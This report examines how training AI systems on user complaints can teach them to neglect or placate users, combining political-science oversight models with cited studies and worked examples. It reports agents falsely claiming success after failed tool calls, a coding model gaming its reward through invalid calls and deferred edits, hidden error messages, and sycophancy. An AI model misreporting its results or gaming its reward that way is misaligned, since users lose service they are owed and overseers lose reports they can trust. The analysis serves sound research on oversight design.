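# Training AI on user complaints, and whether it learns to stay just below the complaint threshold

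## How complaints become a training signal, and what the complaint threshold is

Companies that run AI systems collect complaints from users, including thumbs-down votes, flags, abuse reports and written criticism of answers. Developers use this complaint signal to judge a system, to decide whether to release or withdraw a version, and sometimes to train the system directly. The signal is cheap to collect, and because it comes from real use, it can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But it covers only what users notice and take the trouble to report. If only complaints lower a system's score, training may teach the system to neglect whatever nobody complains about.

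The worry predates AI. Political scientists distinguish fire-alarm oversight, where an overseer waits for affected people to report a problem and then investigates, from police-patrol oversight, where the overseer inspects cases on its own initiative. (An overseer is whoever judges the system and can correct or penalize it, such as a developer or a regulator.)

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight. The booking tool returns an error, but the chatbot replies that the flight is booked. The user can't see the error, so she has nothing to complain about until she gets to the airport, and by then her thumbs-up is already in the feedback data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulated version of this situation in a training experiment. Their simulated users tended to give negative feedback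 when the chatbot mentioned the error, so honesty would probably have lowered its reward.

### From a failure to a label

A failure like this has to pass through several steps before it can change the model, and some failures are lost at each step. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980–81) describes the early steps in its account of how disputes arise before they reach a court. A person has to perceive an injury (naming), turn it into a grievance against someone (blaming), and then voice it (claiming).

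With AI agents, users often have trouble with the first step of complaining, which is recognizing that something went wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with an automatic check of the actual outcome in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, using models of the GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 generation. Among failed tasks, agents claimed success in 45% of airline cases, 47% of retail cases and 3% of telecom cases. The telecom rate may be lower because the simulated user in that setting can check the outcome independently, though Advani notes that isolating the cause would require more settings of this kind.

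Not all these false claims are attempts to dodge a complaint. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports confident fabrication in 6–26% of runs with a tool fault, and the kind of fault mattered more than the model. Tools that returned partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs, whereas after hard denials agents tended to report the failure honestly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) puts the rate of invented values and excuses at 10–25%, depending on the prompt, and attributes it almost entirely to whether the tool's response explicitly indicates the failure. When it does, agents report the failure honestly. So in many cases the agent has missed the fault too, but the user sees a finished job whether or not the agent noticed it.

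Even a user who notices something wrong may blame the airline or her own phrasing rather than the model. Timing also affects which responses get credit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's account of training the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question early on and give it to the concrete answer that comes later. The question gets no credit, even though it may have made the answer possible.

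A user also has to bother to complain. In the review *Complaints and complaining* (1996), Kowalski distinguishes the threshold for dissatisfaction from the threshold for complaining, so a person can be unhappy and stay quiet. Kowalski also links complaining to whether the person expects it to do any good. Voting on a chatbot's answer seldom benefits the voter much. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot received a "love" reaction, a heart that users add by long-pressing the message. This gives some idea of how rare voluntary reactions are, but hearts are praise, so it doesn't estimate the reporting rate, meaning the share of people harmed or badly served who complain.

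The developer also has to keep the report in the training data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case where this didn't happen in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on the reactions of the programmers who use it. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never reached the training data and so never lowered its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

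The developer must then turn whatever it keeps into a label, typically good or bad. A thumbs-down is already a label, but most dissatisfaction in a chat appears in what the user writes next, such as a rephrased request or a message pointing out the mistake, and another model has to recognize this as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user turn in 109 conversations by hand and then ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model, over the same turns. It caught about 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. Newer models presumably do better, but some reactions are still ambiguous. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model that had to interpret users' reactions as yes or no marked about half of them unclear in one dataset.

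Some positive feedback rewards bad responses. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and in the examples they read, they saw users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Still, the complaints that users do make are useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them, with and without simulated feedback. The smaller model fixed 43% of the errors without feedback and 78% with it, while the larger model fixed 86% and 96%. They repeated the test with feedback from real conversations, after discarding complaints that reflected only one user's taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. About 48% of the complaints remained. Feedback raised the share of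 problems fixed from 26% to 53% for the smaller model and from 70% to 89% for the larger. These real-conversation figures are less reliable, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether an answer had been fixed. When only the revision made with feedback solved the problem, an AI judge comparing the two revisions picked it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. An AI judge used in place of users would therefore miss faults that users catch.

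Developers also have to decide how to treat responses that get no feedback. One signal Meta tried for its chat characters was a model that predicts thumbs-down votes. Its training labels were 1 where a user had voted down and 0 everywhere else, so a failure the user didn't notice got the same label as a good answer. Williams and colleagues trained only on conversations with an especially positive or negative rating, which excludes those with no rating. Neither method penalizes the model for an unnoticed failure, and if the misled user gave a thumbs-up, the failure counts as a success.

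### Rewards, filters and alarms

The most direct way to train on complaints is to use them as a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in this kind of training, the developer gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The reward signal is the number that training tries to raise. Developers usually combine several signals, such as correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer, and the weight they give each one shapes the model's behavior.

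Thumbs votes suit this kind of training because they are free and because the method that Williams and colleagues used needs only a good-or-bad label on a single response, not a comparison between two. OpenAI used them as one reward signal for a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days in April 2025. Because users can't rate every response a model produces during training, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react.

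Such a reward measures how the work looks to the person rating it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences mathematically for raters who see only part of what happened. The rater uses those observations to form a belief about what probably happened, then rates the expected value under that belief. Standard training maximizes this apparent value rather than the true value. For example, an assistant that installs software may be able to send its error messages where the user won't see them. If the user takes a screen without errors as a good sign, training rewards hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They prove that when training under these conditions produces something worse than the best behavior, the result shows deceptive inflation, wasteful effort to make a good impression, or both. The problem would disappear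 if the rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

User signals can also be used less directly, to filter training data. Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as a direct reward. Thumbs-ups tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts them learns to favor flattery. The ratio of positive to negative votes also varies between kinds of conversation, so the predictor can score well by recognizing the kind, such as romantic role-play, and ignoring the quality of the reply. Meta instead used two predictors, one for thumbs-ups and one for whether the user keeps chatting, to help rank candidate responses and choose which to train on. Both signals indicate approval, but complaints can also serve as a filter by ruling responses out.

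Complaints can also alert human staff to problems. At Meta, a report about a character can trigger manual review. Staff may also use feedback to decide on releases. Han and colleagues' predictor of love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate across ten versions of the Meta AI chatbot. Because the match was so close, they recommend using the predictor, alongside other checks, to block releases that would lower the rate.

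These uses put very different amounts of pressure on the model. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps with predicted hearts in the reward. A filter only selects among responses the model has already written, and an alarm changes nothing until somebody acts on it. But a team that keeps whichever version draws the fewest complaints, release after release, is also an optimizer (a process or agent that changes behavior to raise a score), though a slower one.

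Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Han and colleagues saw this happen with love reactions, the hearts users leave on messages. People tend to leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Putting a heavy weight on predicted hearts raised love reactions by 28% in a live test. It also raised the share of messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye turn after turn for no reason. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

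### The two thresholds

"Complaint threshold" can mean two things. The personal threshold is how bad service must get before a given person complains. It varies with temperament, the stakes, and how easy it is to complain. The action threshold is how many complaints must come in before the overseer acts.

Poor service or harm that stays below either threshold counts as below-threshold neglect. A chatbot that gives everybody slightly lazy answers may never push anyone past the personal threshold. One that fails a few people badly may push them well past it without producing enough complaints for anyone to act. Suppose it harms 10,000 people out of a million, and one in a hundred of those harmed complains. The developer then receives 100 reports, which could easily pass for background noise.

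The action threshold matters mostly when complaints serve as an alarm. OpenAI did not say how many complaints would have triggered its rollback, and staff judgment probably sets the threshold at most companies. When complaints are used to calculate a reward, each recorded complaint can lower the score a little, with no minimum number required, so the personal threshold matters most.

### Three behaviors, and what settling at the edge requires

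Training on complaints might produce three kinds of bad behavior, and a system can show one without the others. It might provide service just good enough to keep people from complaining. Quality should then bunch just above the complaint threshold, and should fall if people become more tolerant. It might neglect people who never complain while serving those who do well, which would show up as a gap in quality between groups with different reporting rates. Or it might placate people by giving them what they want, against their interest or the overseer's aims, so that they do not complain. Complaints would then fall while an independent check of the results found no improvement, or found them getting worse.

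A penalty for complaints does not by itself make a system settle just above the quality at which people complain. Suppose service quality runs from 0 to 10 and people complain only below 4. Service at 5 and service at 9 both draw no complaints, so the penalty does not push the system from either level toward the other. Quality sinks toward 4 only if the system is also rewarded for something that worse service brings, such as lower computing costs, faster replies or more engagement. It then falls until the expected penalty for complaints outweighs the gain.

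The developers of Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, deliberately gave it a threshold for showing suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the threshold with a simplified reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when she rejects it, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above 25%. The threshold exists only because the reward includes both a gain and a penalty. Without the gain, the best policy would be never to show a suggestion, and without the penalty, it would be to show one every time.

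Companies that deploy chatbots have many goals that compete with reducing complaints. Meta says it optimizes its chat characters for engagement, and any company that pays for computing power saves money when a model does less work. These incentives make it possible for a model to settle just below the complaint threshold, but they don't establish that any of these systems has done so.

A model can also learn neglect without a competing gain, if doing less avoids a penalty. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to people's code, and it once learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from putting off edits, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a fix. Cursor noticed the problem through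 its own monitoring and changed the reward.

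## Theory: what research on fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight predicts

Cursor found through its own monitoring, without waiting for complaints, that Composer was putting off edits. This is a small example of police-patrol oversight. Since the 1980s, political scientists and economists have studied when an overseer should run such checks and when it can rely on complaints. They studied legislatures, agencies and public officials, but a developer has much the same problem, because users see all of a chatbot's answers and the developer's staff read very few.

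### Why legislators prefer alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that the US Congress did oversee federal agencies, mostly through fire alarms, and that legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. They were answering a common criticism that Congress handed complicated work to agencies and then failed to check on them.

Patrols take up legislators' own time and money. *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, gives examples such as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. Congress sets up a fire alarm by making it easier for citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies. It can give them access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court, and help organizing. Those groups then spend most of the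 time and money needed to find problems.

The argument assumes that legislators want to be reelected, and so want credit for solving problems and no blame for causing them. A legislator on patrol will spend many hours on agency decisions that none of her voters care about. If she waits for alarms, she hears only about decisions that bother somebody, and she can take credit for fixing them. Since alarms take little of her time and help her politically, McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress would not neglect oversight. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) similarly notes that routine monitoring brings legislators few votes, while an alarm brings headlines.

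Vague laws give legislators another reason to wait for complaints. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, the 1984 paper argued that legislators often state their goals so vaguely that nobody can tell whether an agency has violated them until someone complains. Similarly, a developer who wants a chatbot to be "helpful" may not be able to tell whether an answer meets that goal until a user complains about it. The complaint can show the developer what "helpful" should have meant.

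This explains why fire-alarm oversight suits legislators. It suits the public equally well only if the people who complain are representative of everyone with grounds to complain. A legislator can respond to every complaint and win every election, yet leave a great deal of harm unaddressed because nobody reported it.

Later researchers also questioned whether alarms work as smoothly as McCubbins and Schwartz suggested. An alarm is useless if nobody responds, and Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew far less about when individual legislators step in, which this report calls the action threshold, than about the procedures for alerting them. Magazinnik's slides also include a criticism by the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies can use procedural rules to their own advantage rather than simply wait for instructions.

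Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, showed that Congress might neglect oversight even if every legislator wanted more of it. In his model, two legislative overseers can each pay for an audit of an agency's costs, and both learn the result no matter who paid, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other. Fire alarms create the same temptation, because it takes time to digest what an interest group reports, and the group may want favors in return. Better audits can make the problem worse by making it more attractive to rely on someone else's. The problem arises when audit costs are in an intermediate range. When audits cost more or less, the model produces the right amount of oversight, so Gailmard's result is consistent with both sides of the original dispute.

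*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. The view that legislators mostly wait for alarms is therefore probably too simple.

### When an overseer can learn from an alarm

People who raise alarms may exaggerate or lie. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, modeled when a legislature can still learn from them. An agency proposes to replace an existing policy, and the legislature doesn't know exactly what the new policy would do. An informed group tells the legislature whether the proposal is better or worse for the legislature than the existing policy, but the group may lie. A third party then reveals the truth with some known probability. The legislature can also spend resources to investigate for itself before it accepts or rejects the proposal.

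Lupia and McCubbins found four conditions that help the legislature learn:

- **A penalty for lying.** If a liar pays a penalty *t* whenever the third party reveals the truth, and this happens with probability *v*, a lie costs *t* × *v* on average. The group won't lie for a gain smaller than that. The legislature still can't be certain that the report is true, but it can rule out the lies that would not have been worth telling.
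- **Costly action.** If the agency had to spend effort to make its proposal, the proposal must change the policy by enough to justify the effort. The legislature learns that the change is fairly large, though not whether it is good.
- **Shared preferences.** A group that wants what the legislature wants has little reason to mislead it.
- **A chance of verification.** A lie is less likely to succeed if somebody may expose it.

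Except in a few extreme cases, none of these four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself. But if all four are absent, the legislature learns nothing from the alarm. If patrols are also too expensive, delegating a decision to the agency amounts to giving up control of it, and the legislature gets a good result only if the agency happens to share its aims.

A thumbs-down vote meets few of the conditions on this list. The user faces no penalty for an unfair vote, and voting takes so little effort that it is weak evidence of how strongly she feels. The developer could verify her complaint by reading the conversation or rerunning the task, but a reward calculated directly from votes skips this step. The remaining condition is shared preferences, so a vote is informative to the extent that the user wants what the developer wants and knows whether she got it.

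Lupia and McCubbins suggest that legislators can make alarms more truthful by encouraging rivals to check each other's claims. A lobbyist is more careful if a competing lobbyist wants to expose his false claims. This works best on issues that many informed groups care about. But in a private conversation with a chatbot, usually only the user could raise an alarm.

### Who has no alarm to pull

*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) calls the people and groups whose reports reach an overseer "sentinels." In the paper, the overseers are voters, who know little about what politicians do in office. A neutral sentinel would tell voters everything it knows. A challenger for a politician's seat reports the politician's mistakes but not her successes. An interested party wants the same policy whatever the facts are.

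Cameron and Gordon use the civil engineers' trade association as an example of an interested party. It will always give the country's roads and bridges a failing grade because its members benefit from more construction. Voters learn little from another failing grade unless they can check it, but if the engineers ever said nothing, that would suggest the bridges were in good shape.

Silence from students is harder to interpret. As Cameron and Gordon note, students complain to a professor when a teaching assistant grades them too low, but never when he grades them too high. A professor who hears no complaints can conclude that few students got less than they deserved, but she can't tell how many got more.

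A sentinel can also complain so often that the overseer stops listening. Cameron and Gordon describe research on US appeals courts, where a judge can write a dissent to alert the Supreme Court. If her views are too extreme, she will dissent over small deviations that the Supreme Court would rather let pass, and the Court may learn to ignore her.

Accurate reports can also do harm if they cover only part of what happened. When voters can see what a politician does but not the consequences, she may choose a popular policy she knows is wrong, which political scientists call pandering. Chatbot users are often in the voters' position, since they see the answer at once but may not learn for months whether the advice was good.

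Some people have no way to raise an alarm. They may not know they have been harmed, or the loss may be spread so thinly that no one person has a reason to complain. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a fake restaurant review and is satisfied with the result. The restaurant's owner loses customers, but she never sees the conversation and cannot rate it.

Epstein and O'Halloran (1995), in *A Theory of Strategic Oversight*, found that the threat of an alarm can win concessions for interest groups even if the groups never raise one, because agencies often moderate their proposals to get the groups' support. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, analyzed how one-sided information from outside leads to one-sided political control. So an agency that never draws a complaint may be doing its job well, or it may be giving the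 groups that could complain whatever they want at the expense of those that can't.

### Why an official gives in

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, the economist Canice Prendergast (2003) turns this last possibility into a precise argument. He considers officials who decide whether clients get something they want, such as a patient seeking approval for a medical procedure, an immigrant seeking a green card, or a suspect trying to avoid arrest. Clients want it whether or not they qualify, while the overseer wants only those who qualify to get it.

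The model runs in five steps:

1. The overseer commits to a penalty *D* for any wrong decision it discovers, and to how often it will investigate each kind of case.
2. The official examines the client's case. If she makes an effort, her judgment is correct with probability *q*, which is more than one half. The client knows for certain whether he qualifies.
3. The official gives or refuses the benefit.
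4. The client complains or stays silent.
5. The overseer investigates some cases. If it discovers a mistake, it reverses the decision and penalizes the official.

Complaining costs the client a very small amount, and the overseer never draws the wrong conclusion from an investigation. A client who doesn't qualify has no reason to complain about a refusal, because an investigation would only confirm it. A client who is wrongly refused does complain, but one who wrongly receives the benefit stays silent, because a complaint could only take it away. Clients therefore complain only about real mistakes, and they stay silent after an approval whether or not it was correct.

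If the official concludes that a client doesn't qualify and refuses him, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, and in that case he complains. The overseer investigates a complaint with probability *c*, so the official's expected penalty for refusing is (1 − *q*) × *c* × *D*.

She could instead approve him against her judgment. He won't complain, so she is penalized only if the overseer audits the approval and her judgment was right. Let *s* be the probability that the overseer audits an approval that drew no complaint. Her expected penalty for giving in is *q* × *s* × *D*.

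She refuses honestly only if refusing carries no greater risk than giving in. The penalty *D* appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

(1 − *q*) × *c* ≤ *q* × *s*.

If the overseer never audits silent approvals, *s* is zero and giving in is safe. Even an official who is right 99% of the time does better by approving everybody. Harsher penalties don't help, because they increase the expected punishment for both kinds of mistake in the same proportion. Only audits of silent approvals make giving in risky. For instance, if the overseer investigates every complaint and the official is right 80% of the time, the overseer has to audit at least a quarter of silent approvals to deter her from giving in.

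Prendergast quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote of such officials that "all that matters is that there are not 'too many' complaints." Prendergast's official has learned that granting requests is the surest way to avoid complaints.

The benefit of correcting mistakes may not be enough to make an overseer do the audits it needs. Prendergast considers how often an overseer would investigate if it didn't have to worry about the official's incentives. It would keep investigating until the cost of one more investigation equaled the expected benefit of catching a mistake. A complaint is certain to reveal a mistake, so the overseer would investigate complaints often. It would audit honest approvals much less, because only a fraction 1 − *q* of them are wrong. Prendergast compares these audits to a police chief sampling everyone her officers did not arrest, hoping to find the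 few they should have.

In his main example, an investigation rate of *r* costs *r*²/2, so the marginal cost is *r*. The best rate therefore equals the chance of finding a mistake, which is 1 for complaints and 1 − *q* for silent approvals. Putting these rates into the condition for honesty gives (1 − *q*) ≤ *q*(1 − *q*), which is true only if *q* is 1. So if an overseer targets mistakes efficiently, any official who is ever wrong will placate her clients.

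The answer can change if the overseer can audit a fair share of silent cases with little effort, because it may then do enough auditing for its own reasons to keep refusals honest. The conflict would also vanish if clients reported mistakes in their own favor. Silence would then mean that the official was right, and giving in would make a complaint more likely.

### How the overseer adapts

When efficient investigation makes officials placate, the overseer has to change something, and Prendergast derives four results.

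The overseer ignores some valid complaints, even though every complaint in the model reveals a mistake that it could correct. This lowers *c*, which makes an honest refusal less dangerous for the official. The overseer also raises *s* by auditing more silent approvals than the number of mistakes in them would justify. Both measures have drawbacks, so it uses some of each.

How far the overseer under-investigates complaints depends on how good the official's judgment is. In an example where effort is almost no burden to the official and she can only guess without it, the overseer finds incentives worthwhile only if effort makes her right more than 53% of the time. Just above that point, the overseer investigates complaints 30% less often than would be efficient. The gap shrinks as her judgment improves, because an official who is nearly always right has little to fear from refusing. Oddly,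 the overseer ignores more valid complaints about incompetent officials than about competent ones, because incompetent officials are more afraid of complaints and so more likely to give in.

Decisions also take longer. If the official can collect more information by waiting, the delay makes her surer of her refusals and less worried about a complaint. The overseer therefore asks her to wait longer than the information alone would justify.

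Finally, oversight becomes biased against clients. The overseer does too little about wrongful refusals, which it would have reversed, and scrutinizes approvals too much, which it may also reverse. Clients receive the benefit less often than they would under efficient investigation. With the costs in Prendergast's main example, the overseer also investigates more cases in total but corrects fewer mistakes.

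These results match the common view that bureaucracies are slow, ignore complaints and like to say no. That doesn't prove Prendergast's explanation, because an underfunded office would also be slow and ignore complaints, and he says he isn't trying to excuse all inefficiency. The more distinctive prediction is that officials will hold back when an overseer starts taking complaints more seriously, and Prendergast cites a fall in arrests by the Los Angeles police as evidence. In Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, an article about his research, he recommends that agencies ignore some legitimate complaints, within reason, and look more closely where complaints are noticeably lacking.

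Prendergast also points out that clients who want only what they ought to have can choose for themselves, without an official. Society employs officials where it can't trust clients to choose, and it can't trust those clients to report mistakes in their favor either. Complaints are therefore least reliable in the jobs that require officials.

### What carries over to a trained model

A chatbot is in the official's position only for some requests. A programmer who wants working code wants the same thing as the chatbot's developer, and will be annoyed if the code fails. Someone who wants praise for a bad business plan, or help with something the model should refuse, is more like Prendergast's client. Liu and colleagues give examples of users praising a model for complying with such requests, as Prendergast's argument would predict.

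Complaints about chatbots may be even more one-sided than complaints about officials. Prendergast acknowledges that other people can sometimes complain about a mistake in the client's favor, as when a crime victim objects that the police failed to arrest a suspect. He thinks his model applies best where the people harmed don't know about the mistake or are too poorly organized to protest. In a private chat, usually only the user knows what the chatbot wrote.

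Prendergast also assumes that his official wants to avoid investigation, and he suggests thinking of someone who loses her job if the overseer finds a mistake. This assumption doesn't carry over to a language model, which has no salary or career to protect. In reinforcement learning, the reward signal takes the place of that motive. If refusals lower the score more often than compliance does, training will make refusals rarer, whether or not the model has anything resembling a fear of being caught.

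The official also knows the rules in advance, so she can estimate her chances of an audit and behave well before one ever happens. A model in training adjusts to the scores it receives, whether or not it knows the rules, so a developer generally can't deter it by announcing audits. The audit results have to affect the reward or the training data, and the audits have to be frequent enough for training to pick up the pattern. A model that has learned about the audits some other way, for example from its prompt, might be an exception.

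In Prendergast's model, an official is penalized only when an investigation shows that she was wrong. A reward based on thumbs-down votes penalizes the AI for any complaint, and nobody checks whether it was fair. Prendergast deliberately rules out nuisance complaints, but a user who dislikes a correct refusal can vote it down with one tap. The AI then loses as much reward for a correct refusal as for a mistaken one. It should therefore be under more pressure to placate than Prendergast's official is.

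Users also know less than his clients, who always know whether they qualify. The user in the flight example didn't know that her booking had failed. The chatbot cases that draw no complaint therefore include ordinary failures that the user would have reported if she had known about them, as well as favors she would rather keep quiet about.

Developers have some options that Prendergast's overseer lacks. The overseer applies the same penalty to every mistake, so the penalty cancels out of the condition for honesty. Developers can penalize a failed audit much more heavily than a complaint, so that fewer audits are enough. They can also investigate a complaint and fix the fault without counting the complaint in the model's reward. Prendergast's overseer can similarly remove the official's reason to placate by setting the penalty to zero, but the official then stops making an effort. A model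 can still learn from other rewards, such as whether its code passes a test.

Prendergast's model is about placating people, and it makes no prediction about whether a system trained on complaints would settle just below the complaint threshold. His official can only give the benefit or refuse it, so she can't let her service get gradually worse until it is only just good enough to prevent complaints.

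For the failures that these models do cover, their logic leads to the following predictions, extended here to users who can't tell that something went wrong:

| Failure | What alarms do | When patrols earn their cost |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrongly refuses someone who knows it | Catch it, if complaining is easy and the overseer responds | Seldom, since complaints already point to the mistakes |
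| The system wrongly gives someone what they want | Miss it, and encourage more of it if complaints carry a penalty | When the system would otherwise give in to avoid complaints |
| The system serves someone badly without their noticing | Miss it | When the overseer can check the outcome more easily than the user can |
| The system harms someone outside the conversation | Miss it, unless that person finds out and has a way to report it | When the harm is serious and nobody else is likely to report it |
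| Someone complains about a correct decision | Raise a false alarm | When verifying complaints costs less than acting on false ones |

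## Theory: where an optimizer settles when only complaints are penalized

Unlike Prendergast's official, a chatbot can reduce its effort by small amounts. It can check one source when it should check three, skim a long document, or stop testing code slightly too early. Each shortcut saves computing power. How many shortcuts would a system take if only complaints lowered its score?

### A worked example

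The numbers in this example are an illustration. They keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real product.

Let *n* stand for neglect, which runs from 0 (the best service the system can give) to 1 (no useful service at all). Each unit of neglect saves the system 1. Users' personal thresholds range evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, so at *n* = 0.2 nobody has enough to complain about, at 0.4 half the users do, and at 0.6 they all do. A user past her threshold complains with probability *v*, which is less than 1 if some users don't notice the problem or don't bother to report it. Each complaint costs the system 5. Its average score per user is therefore

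score = *n* − 5 × *v* × (share of users past their threshold).

Suppose first that *v* is 1, so everyone with something to complain about does so. Up to *n* = 0.2 there are no complaints, and the score rises with neglect. Beyond that point, another 0.01 of neglect adds 0.01 to the score but pushes 2.5% of users past their thresholds, which subtracts 0.125. The best *n* is therefore 0.2, just before the most easily annoyed users start to complain. More tolerant users get the same service, so they are also protected from further neglect.

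A harsher penalty would not improve this result. If the penalty were 50 per complaint, the best *n* would still be 0.2, because there are no complaints at that level.

As *v* falls from 1 to 0.16, the best *n* stays at 0.2. Below 0.16 it jumps to 1, because under full neglect every user is past her threshold, and the resulting score of 1 − 5*v* now beats the 0.2 that the system can get without complaints. An overseer who saw good service at a reporting rate of 20% would have no hint that service could collapse at 15%. A harsher penalty does help here. If *v* is 0.1, any penalty above 8 per complaint brings the best *n* back to 0.2. The right penalty thus depends on the reporting rate, which the overseer can't work out from the complaints alone and may need surveys to estimate.

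### Users who never complain

An average reporting rate can hide large differences between users. For example, 10% of users might always complain once past their thresholds, while 90% never do.

If the system can't tell the two groups apart, its best *n* depends on the average *v*, which is 0.1. The best *n* is then 1, and 10% of users complain. If it can tell them apart, the best *n* is 0.2 for the complainers and 1 for everyone else. Average neglect is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92, and complaints fall to zero.

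The second system still gives 90% of users nothing useful, but an overseer who watched only the complaint rate would think it had solved the problem. Raising the penalty for complaints would not help these users, because they never complain. In the first system, a higher penalty would help everyone, because the system can avoid complaints only by treating all users well enough to satisfy those quickest to complain.

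The difference depends on whether a system has any clue about who will complain. A chatbot might get one from a user's earlier messages or from stored notes about past conversations. Predicting complaints would be harder for a system that receives each request without context.

### What a few audits change

Suppose the overseer also audits a random share *a* of cases and imposes a penalty of 50*n* for the neglect it finds. The penalty averages 50*a* × *n* per user, while the neglect saves the system *n*. When *a* is above 2%, the average penalty exceeds the saving at every level of neglect, so the best *n* is 0 for both complainers and silent users.

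The audits work because they penalize any neglect, even amounts well below anyone's complaint threshold. With a penalty of only 5*n*, the overseer would have to audit more than 20% of cases.

Smaller shares of audits also help if the system can't identify the complainers:

| Share of cases audited | Best *n* if the system can't tell who complains | Best *n* if it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for everyone | 0.2 for complainers, 1 for the rest |
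| 1% | 0.2 for everyone | 0.2 for complainers, 1 for the rest |
| 3% | 0 for everyone | 0 for everyone |

With 1% audited, the penalties from audits and complaints in the middle column are together enough to deter full neglect, though neither would be enough alone. The exact threshold is an audit rate of 0.75%. In the right-hand column, other people's complaints don't protect the silent users, so only audits can deter neglect of them.

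These results assume that an audit measures neglect perfectly and that the system can't recognize which cases the overseer will audit. If it could, it would serve those cases well and neglect the others. Auditing 2% also only removes the incentive to neglect cases. The sample size needed to measure how much neglect there is must be calculated separately.

### Why the best score lies on the limit

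The result of exactly 0.2 is an example of complementary slackness, a general rule in optimization. Suppose an optimizer raises its score subject to a limit, such as "neglect may not exceed 0.2." The limit is binding if loosening it slightly would allow a better score. When a limit is binding, the optimum lies on it. If the optimizer stopped below the limit and could raise its score by moving closer, it would not yet be at the optimum.

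The rule has a compact form. Let the shadow price be the amount by which the best score rises for each unit that the limit loosens. Then

shadow price × unused room = 0.

At least one of the shadow price and the unused room has to be zero. In the example, moving the limit from 0.2 to 0.21 would add 0.01 to the score, so the shadow price is 1 and the unused room is zero.

Under the same rule, a system could stop short of the complaint threshold. If users with half-finished tasks come back and ask again, neglect beyond 0.1 might use more computing power than it saves. The system would then stop at 0.1, even if users would tolerate more neglect. This may be the normal case for many tasks, and a developer could encourage it by penalizing the system for the follow-up work that poor answers cause.

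Exact bunching at the threshold also requires exact control. Suppose *v* is 1 again and actual neglect is equally likely to land anywhere within 0.1 of the level the system aims for. Aiming at the complaint threshold of 0.2 would put half of all cases above it. The best aim is about 0.12, which leaves a safety margin of 0.08. A margin of 0.1 would prevent every complaint, but the savings from slightly more neglect outweigh an occasional complaint.

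If the system becomes more precise, so that neglect lands within 0.02 of the level it aims for, the best level to aim for rises to about 0.18, and average service gets worse. Because a less precise system needs a wider margin below the complaint threshold, a researcher looking for a sharp cluster of quality at the threshold may find a blurred one somewhat on the better side of it, even if the complaint penalty keeps quality there.

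The shape of the penalty also matters. In the example, the penalty rises by 5 with each further complaint. If an overseer instead takes action, such as withdrawing the product, only when complaints reach a threshold, the penalty jumps at that threshold.

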